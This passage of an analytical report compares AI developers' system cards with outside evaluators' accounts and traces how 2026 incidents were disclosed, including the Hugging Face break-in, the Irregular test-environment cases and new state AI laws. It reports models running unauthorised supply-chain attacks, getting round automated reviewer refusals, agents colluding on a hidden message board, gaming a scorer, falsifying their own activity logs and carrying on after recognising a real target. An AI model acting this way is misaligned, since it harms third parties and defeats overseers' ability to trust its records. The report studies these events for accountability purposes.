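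OpenAI has also edited the card since publication. On 9 September it added a warning that not observing failures does not show that Astra is reliable across settings. It also removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded, to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a configuration error. OpenAI recorded these changes in a dated log, which is good practice. But people who read the card on release day, when most press coverage appears, saw fewer caveats than it now contains.

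### One test in two accounts

On 28 September, 25 days after the card came out, AISI published its own account of the unauthorised attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main results. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people later install.

| | OpenAI's card | AISI's account, as Help Net Security reports it |
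|---|---|---|
| Rate with unclear limits | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | Complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs |
| Rate with explicit limits | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | "Occasionally" |
| Earlier models | No figures | 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 |
| Asking permission | Astra often asked (81%), but sometimes went ahead on automated messages alone (27%) | Astra often asked; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did |
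| Cyber classifiers | Not mentioned | Off |

The figures for earlier models make the largest difference, because they show that Astra carried out these attacks more than four times as often as the model it replaced. A reader without those figures sees a 12% rate that clearer instructions nearly eliminate, in a document whose summary describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying in scope.

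OpenAI had its own evidence for that description. In one test, it gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted a decoy outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, after an automated reviewer refused to let the model take an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning such as an access error, the rates were 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for Astra.

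OpenAI's tests and AISI's test rank the two models in opposite orders. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's decoy test involved two planted services, while AISI simulated a whole internet, including software maintainers for the model to deceive. The disagreement still matters for the decision to release Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that Astra is harder to monitor, but says it is confident in releasing the model because its alignment tests show Astra respecting restrictions more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI's comparison, which was not in the card, is evidence against that premise for at least one kind of situation.

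A reader can't tell from the two accounts whether OpenAI had the comparison and left it out. According to the card, AISI was still running follow-up experiments, and AISI may not have tested the older models by 3 September.

The two rates for Astra also differ by more than chance would easily explain. If the 499 runs were independent, 60 attacks imply a true rate between roughly 9% and 15%. AISI's 29.2% counts only complete supply-chain attacks, a narrower category than the malicious actions OpenAI describes. It should therefore have been lower if both rates came from the same runs. The most likely explanation is that AISI used different scenarios or a later set of runs for its own publication.

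The card also left out a detail that could have helped OpenAI. Its description of the test does not mention that AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so readers could have assumed that the 12% applied to the product on sale. Press coverage can also make results look worse than they are. Help Net Security reported in its headline that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", but the 29.2% comes from runs before AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was in scope.

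AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against real people during a test, offers a second pair of accounts to compare, although the developer's account is a statement and not a system card. AISI attributed two of the 19 actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's statement first describes the test conditions, including the gap in the instructions that AISI had named as a possible cause, and then also reports two actions. That count is more exact than the one in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for "some of them".

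### One set of questions with three scores

The Astra card lets readers compare SecureBio's and OpenAI's scores on SecureBio's virology questions. SecureBio reports 57.8%. OpenAI ran what appears to be the same test, with 322 questions, and reports 55.78% and 63.11%.

Most of the spread comes from how each of them treats refusals. Let *c* be the share of questions the model answers correctly and *r* the share it refuses. There are three reasonable scores:

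- *c*, which treats a refusal as a wrong answer
- *c* + *r*, which treats a refusal as a correct answer, on the grounds that the model might have known it
- *c* / (1 − *r*), which drops the refused questions

OpenAI's two figures are the first and second, so *r* is 63.11 − 55.78, or about 7.3%. SecureBio uses the third. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's run gives 55.78 / 0.927, or about 60.2%. The remaining 2.4-point gap is small enough to come from ordinary variation between runs or from SecureBio having tested a pre-release version.

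In this case the developer published the more alarming number. OpenAI uses the second method to get a cautious upper bound, and Astra passes OpenAI's 31% warning level under all three methods.

On another test, the way refusals are counted determines whether the model reaches the warning level. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as correct. A developer that reported only the first figure could truthfully say that its model fell well short of the warning level, even though the model had declined to answer about a quarter of the questions. Readers therefore need to know the scoring rule as well as the score to compare a system card with an evaluator's report.

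### The version tested and the date of the card

An evaluator may test something different from what the developer releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a section on AISI's testing of the model's cyber safeguards. After the tests exposed a problem, OpenAI said it had fixed it, and that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That fairly describes who had verified the last fix, but it is not evidence that the fix failed.

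Evaluators' own figures also change between reports. In its first results on GPT-5.5, AISI recorded two complete attacks in ten attempts on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, AISI was reporting three in ten. Its score for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks was 73% in April and 68.6% in a comparison with GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. Such differences can come from revised tasks or new runs. A reader who found the older figure in a developer's card and the newer one on AISI's website might wrongly suspect the developer of distorting the result.

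Some findings come too late to appear in a system card published at launch. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On 1 December AISI announced that Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network with no planted way in, in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research domains, and the model starts with a network connection but no login details. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator without further guidance from AISI.

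The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because the two testers meant different things by "hardened" and AISI had made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for login details because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI had already rated Astra at its highest level of cyber capability on other evidence, so the new result supports the rating in the September card. The result also adds a demonstration by a government body, with a comparison to the previous model, three months after customers began using Astra.

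The test also took a long time, with a median of 42.6 hours per run for Astra. An evaluator with three days, as Apollo had, could fit in one round of such runs but would have little time left to check the results or fix a faulty set-up.

AISI tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same range. OpenAI told TRT Haber that AISI had a pre-release version (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). OpenAI released the model about two weeks before AISI published its findings, which the British prime minister saw before the public did. OpenAI pointed out that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help than the version AISI tested. That difference matters for what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but less for what would happen if someone got past the safeguards or stole the model.

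### How other developers report outside tests

Anthropic's system cards vary in how much they pass on from outside testing. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the models' ability to automate AI research remains well below that of its engineers, and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". That could mean that the testing strongly supported the conclusion, or that it was too weak to contradict it. Such a phrase also could not have conveyed METR's objection to how well Anthropic's February risk report supported its conclusion.

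According to Anthropic's summary, the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists cyber-range testing by AISI alongside five capability evaluations. The Claude Sonnet 5 card has a separate section on external testing near the front, where it is easy to find.

Anthropic has also cited outside evidence that weakens one of its own favourable results. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, but in a passage of the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic warns that internal and external analysis suggests the model can often recognise a test without mentioning it. The passage gives no figure for this and doesn't name the outside analysts. The warning is still more useful than many precise figures in system cards, because it changes how readers should interpret the favourable result.

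Google has been vaguer about who its testers are. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely with Google. It has said that external raters help red-team the Gemini app, which the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of developers' disclosures about their AI agents, records as third-party involvement "mentioned, but not named". A commenter on thezvi's review of the Gemini 3 documents argues that if readers knew who the testers were, the testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

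Timing is also hard to check for Google's models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows only the date when Google published or last updated each card. Gemini 4 Argon's date, 13 October 2026, is marked as an update, so a reader can't tell from the list whether the first version of the card came out with the model.

The documents also have no common structure. According to Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Google spread its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four main areas of risk and treats misalignment as exploratory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers misuse and loss of control first, then assesses dangerous capabilities separately. Samadi describes Meta's documentation for Muse Spark as much more explicit about thresholds,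 external evaluations and release decisions than the early GPT-4 material.

The next table compares the developers' documents on outside testing.

| Document | Outside testing | How the developer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Five named testers and four unnamed firms | Mostly numbers, with limitations; absent from the summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI on cyber safeguards; outside red-teaming | Separate sections for each |
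| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | METR on automating AI research | One phrase in the summary |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | AISI on cyber ranges | Listed with the capability evaluations |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Unnamed analysts on test awareness | In words, as a caveat to Anthropic's own metric |
| Google, Gemini app | External raters | Testers not named |

Downloadable models are a separate case because anyone can obtain them. AISI tested one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it could publish its findings regardless of what DeepSeek put in its own documents.

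### Grading the documents

Several projects compare these documents across companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's ratings of AI developers, covers each kind of risk separately. In the July 2025 version, reviewers noted whether each developer had reported any tests for that risk, how detailed the report was, whether it gave human or AI baselines, and whether outsiders had been involved. They described OpenAI's reporting on its tests of AI self-improvement as having a "moderate to high level of detail" and noted that METR had done an additional evaluation. Some developers' entries read "None".

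In the November 2025 version, the Future of Life Institute breaks the reports down further, listing what a developer's cyber tests covered, how the developer set them up and which pages of the system card describe them. One entry includes an assessment by an outside firm, Pattern Lab, as part of the developer's evaluation, so the firm's work counts towards the developer's record.

This is useful as an inventory, but it rewards documentation, and better documentation doesn't always mean a safer model. Suppose two companies' models attack out-of-scope targets equally often. One company invites AISI to test for this and publishes the rate, while the other never runs the test. The first company gets a better disclosure grade but a worse headline, even though the models are equally dangerous. A reader who judged safety by either the grades or the headlines would wrongly conclude that one model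 was safer.

Page counts and levels of detail also don't show how many of the tests the model recognised as tests. The July sheet, for example, credits one developer with the industry's first comprehensive alignment assessment, gives its length as 30 pages, and notes additional testing by Apollo. Apollo's contribution to the Astra card would look good on such a sheet, with a named tester, large samples and precise rates, yet Apollo itself said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

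The AI Agent Index's entry for Gemini repeats Google DeepMind's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the company's first threshold for autonomy, but it doesn't establish whether that conclusion was right. Because the index relies on public material, it also can't distinguish a company that did no outside testing from one that did some and didn't disclose it.

Samadi's comparison is qualitative and "deliberately asymmetrical". One document dates from the GPT-4 era and the others are much later, so the comparison is better evidence of how these documents have changed than of which company is most open today. Samadi mainly argues that a document's form affects what readers can learn from it. The Astra card supports this, since OpenAI published AISI's result in section 8 but left it out of the summary.

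All these methods begin with the developer's own document. Even a careful grader reading the Astra card on 3 September would have given OpenAI credit for reporting AISI's test, and could not have known that Astra would turn out worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on it. To catch that, a grader would have to compare the card with the evaluator's account, which may not be independent either. METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, which was not true of any other report on METR's website at the time.

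### The reasons developers give for omissions

A developer may release a model before publishing its test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had gone through pre-release testing and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations.

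Other omissions depend on what counts as a new model. After the Gemini card appeared, Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both positions save work on minor releases, but an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune objected to Google's policy because a version trained further for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model.

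Developers' most persuasive reason for withholding material is that it could help an attacker. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal report. It withholds its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outside experts for criticism. It also withholds the names of software in which Astra found unknown flaws, and has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. The reason for withholding a name is temporary, because naming the software no longer helps an attacker much once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

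## Incidents of 2026 and how long disclosure took

Several models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, mostly during tests of hacking ability that should have stayed inside closed environments. If the developer stays quiet about a break-in, the affected company may not know that anyone got in, whereas leaving a test result out of a system card means readers know less about the model.

In the most serious known case, in July, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A separate group of cases involved Irregular, the security company whose tests of GPT-6 Astra appear in OpenAI's system card. One of Irregular's test environments had internet access by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to get into real organisations' systems.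 Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业，四巨头模型越狱事故均出自同一评测公司* (2026) also attributes the Hugging Face break-in to Irregular. That appears to be a mistake, because OpenAI reported that it happened during an internal evaluation.

### What happened when

Most of the dates in the table come from the developers. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case includes a detailed timeline, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the three break-ins by Claude models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular notified the other developers that had used it. The last row concerns an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Dashes mark missing dates.

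| Case | Event | Developer learned | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Independent account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | White House adviser briefed by 23 July | 21 July | 26 August |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | – | Late July | By 4 August | – | 4 August | – |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | – | 30 July | Under discussion in July |
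| Meta model, one organisation | – | Late July | – | – | 5 August | – |
| Google model, three companies | May | Late July | Yes, no date | Yes according to Huxiu, no date | 18 September | – |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare files | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | – | – |

Three of the six cases have no recorded notice to a government. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. Anthropic's list of the parties it notified includes no government body. Huxiu reports that Google informed federal regulators, but Huxiu made an error about Hugging Face, so Google or a regulator needs to confirm the claim.

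### Slow detection and slow disclosure

A long gap between an incident and its publication can mean that the developer didn't notice the incident, or that it noticed but didn't disclose it. Better monitoring would help with the first problem and a duty to disclose with the second. The next table separates the two where the dates allow. In the figures for the cases at Irregular other than Anthropic's, we assume that the developer learned of the incident between 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and 31 July.

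| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, earliest break-in | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Unknown | 4–8 days |
| Meta | Unknown | 5–9 days |
| Google | 57–91 days | 49–53 days |
| Medicare files | 84 days from event to government notice | Cannot be separated |

Anthropic published within a week of finding out about its break-ins, while Google knew about its incident for seven weeks before publishing. The total time from event to publication was similar, at 91 to 120 days for Anthropic's earliest break-in and 110 to 140 days for Google's incident.

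The Australian case can't be divided in this way. The agent opened the files on 18 June and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates are consistent with the company finding out in June and waiting until September to tell the government, or finding out in September and telling it the same day. A regulator would face the same uncertainty if its reporting form required only the date of the event.

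### The warnings OpenAI missed

The nine-day figure for the Hugging Face case understates the delay, because it counts from the break-in and OpenAI had signs of trouble much earlier.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that should have been working alone were sharing information. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

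OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders handling the 5 July incident. One team had seen the behaviour weeks earlier, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests didn't know what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

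Any disclosure rule whose deadline runs from when the company "knows" something would be difficult to apply here, because it is unclear when OpenAI knew. A report on the 5 July compromise would have come six days before the break-in, although no outside company had yet suffered the damage that followed. OpenAI says it is now writing severity levels that will require staff to escalate signs such as agents trying to get round security controls or coordinating without permission. It also plans to settle in advance who makes the important decisions, including those about notifying affected parties.

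Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face login details among its agents' files until 20 July, after a further security alert. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

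### One disclosure led to others

Anthropic's disclosure was delayed because nobody had checked its records, which had contained evidence of the earliest cases since April. The company began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three break-ins by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In the worst case, a model had got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful code from a test ran on 15 real systems. Hugging Face raised the alarm when it was the victim, but a developer can't count on victims to do that.

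Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, Irregular later told CNBC that the same fault in its test environment had caused all the incidents and that Anthropic had flagged it first. Irregular had contacted the other developers by the end of July.

Within about ten days of OpenAI's announcement, four developers learned of break-ins they had missed, some two or three months old. This is good evidence that publication can help other companies detect problems, though it is a single chain of events that depended on Anthropic choosing to search. A confidential report to a government office might have had the same effect, but only if the office had passed the warning on quickly.

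Anthropic urged other developers to carry out reviews like its own, which showed how the models behaved as well as that break-ins had occurred. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, while a newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases, and describes them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description fits the Opus 4.7 runs poorly, and readers know about those runs because Anthropic published them.

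### Two companies and the press

Meta and Google both went public after journalists had the story. Irregular had told Meta about the break-in, and Meta had started an investigation. Mann then reported the break-in for The Information in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, and Meta confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). Meta had known for little more than a week at most, so it may have been about to publish anyway. It promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts.

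In a short first statement, as carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. One of Mann's sources added that the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for a time-stamped account running from the model's first unauthorised action to the final repair (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked when Meta detected the problem, when it notified the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency, and if so which one and what information it gave. She also asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and if so why Meta had not disclosed it. She gave Meta a month, until 7 September,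 to provide facts that a standard incident report could have supplied at the start.

Google's case is the clearest example of slow disclosure. Google confirmed the three break-ins on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. By then it was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

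Google did not think a public statement was necessary because the model had done no damage to the companies, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Google said it had made sure all three companies were informed, and that the model stopped in each case once it identified the company as real. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security, called the model's behaviour appropriate, Huxiu reports, but security experts replied that entering someone's systems without permission is an attack whatever happens next.

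If Google's account is right, the people who most urgently needed to know about the incident knew. But the argument for silence assumes that no harm occurred and that the model behaved well, and Google made both judgements about its own product. Huxiu reports that Google has not identified the version of Gemini involved, so customers can't tell whether they use it. Other developers could also have used the information in July, because a model that stops when it recognises a real target is a useful comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, which didn't stop.

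The 49 to 53 days in the table also make Google look somewhat more forthcoming than it was. Google had decided it didn't need to publish, so the figure measures how long a newspaper took to find out.

### The testing firm's position

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a small company with about 35 employees. It knew about the cases in its test environment before the public did, and it informed the developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* also said that the necessary steps had been taken to notify affected parties.

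Irregular was much less open with everyone else. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, The Record reports that it asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were the only companies to have had the problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and Irregular couldn't give further details. According to Constantin's dates, Irregular had already told Google by then. Irregular later published what it called key findings, but according to The Record the post didn't give the total number of incidents.

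When OpenAI published its own case at Irregular, it mentioned that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other labs, which it didn't name. Google's case stayed private for more than six weeks after that.

Irregular probably had no legal duty to tell the public, because the US has no general disclosure requirement for testing firms or developers. Confidentiality terms may have prevented it from speaking, but this is hard to establish because contracts between developers and evaluators are rarely public. It may also have chosen to stay quiet, since the developers are its customers and the fault was in its own environment.

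Either way, Irregular had little to gain from disclosure. Outside evaluators normally report on someone else's product, but a full report here would have exposed Irregular's own mistake as well as the models' conduct. At least one client also preferred to say nothing.

A reporting duty that applied only to developers would have produced four separate reports of one shared fault, possibly weeks apart. Irregular could have described all four together in late July. If it had been required to report to a single government office, even confidentially, officials could have seen the pattern before any newspaper did.

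### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case changed as it learned more. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in to obtain the solutions to a test, but didn't mention that agents had worked together. A presentation at the Black Hat security conference revealed the message board on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). The technical report revealed the missed warnings on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. A prompt, honest disclosure can still be wrong or incomplete, so a rule that demands speed also needs to require updates.

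On the day OpenAI released its technical report, METR published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

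METR also reached a different view of the motive, which was that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check also whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's account of 26 August, which METR's work informed, agrees on this point.

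The change matters for prevention because agents that try to make cheating look legitimate are trying to deceive whoever checks their work. Making the answer file more secure doesn't address that deception. OpenAI could have responded that way if the agents had only been trying to get the answers.

METR found that some agents had pursued this aim by tampering with the records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR saw no sign of larger concealment but couldn't rule it out. Every timeline in a disclosure depends on logs like these. If agents can alter them, a developer may publish a false account in good faith, so someone else needs to check the records as well as the conclusions.

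On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this evidence and asked for better. By the third visit, OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, though some overlapped with the first set. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the data contained a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, it would have relied on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

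OpenAI still controlled the boundaries:

- **Dates.** It limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work.
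- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the high-level scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had contained more than 100.

METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that it had worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider how a report's wording might affect future invitations.

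OpenAI is the only source for matters outside METR's scope. For example, OpenAI says that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. This claim is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

When Anthropic published its three cases, it said it was talking to METR about a review that would include access to all the transcripts. Such a review would be most useful for checking Google's claim that its model stopped each time, because Google used that claim to justify saying nothing.

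### The cases nobody can count

These delays come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered and disclosed, so they exclude break-ins that no one noticed or that a developer kept quiet. Delays across all incidents are therefore probably longer than the table suggests, and an average of the known ones would mean little.

The known cases also came to light close together. Hugging Face noticed an attack, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic, Meta and Google followed with disclosures within about two months. During the same period, AISI discovered unauthorised actions in its own live-internet tests. The timing probably reflects when people were looking more than when models misbehaved.

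On 28 July OpenAI mentioned that its models had accessed a few outside accounts during other evaluations, in addition to four accounts on four services connected with the Hugging Face attack. Its August report disclosed that an agent had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May, and that other agents had used more exposed logins on 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack. The 13 May case became public after 105 days, and only because a larger incident had prompted a search.

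METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. By mid-September, outside researchers had identified additional incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents, CNA reports.

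Among these disclosures, only Anthropic's review includes a clear count of the runs searched. The break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system, because it depends on how many runs happened to have an open connection and a target within reach. The review also covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not find anything Claude did during training or customer use.

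## Laws in force and how developers have complied

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety information about new models and to report the most serious incidents to the state. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face although these rules didn't cover it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

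New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and the EU has its own rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But the California, New York and EU rules all let developers summarise their risk assessments for the public, and none requires them to publish an outside evaluator's report in full.

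### The main requirements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The stricter duties and all the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

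Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
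- by evading the control of its developer or user

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of the wording of California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the new state office that will receive their reports.

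The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out steps developers can take to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

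| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
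| What the public gets | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What government gets | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus an ownership statement | Framework, model report and incident reports |
| Government recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
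| Deadline for the report on a model | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | Normally before the model goes on the EU market |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted cuts from published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
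| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California can fine only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these, and most developers are far larger, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent. They might worry more about a public lawsuit by the state's Attorney General, who alone can seek the penalty.

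Illinois and California have also passed laws on audits. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. CBS News' report on the two laws, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, mentions no duty on a frontier developer to hire one of these auditors or publish the result, although its headline refers to "requiring independent audits".

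### What California's public report can leave out

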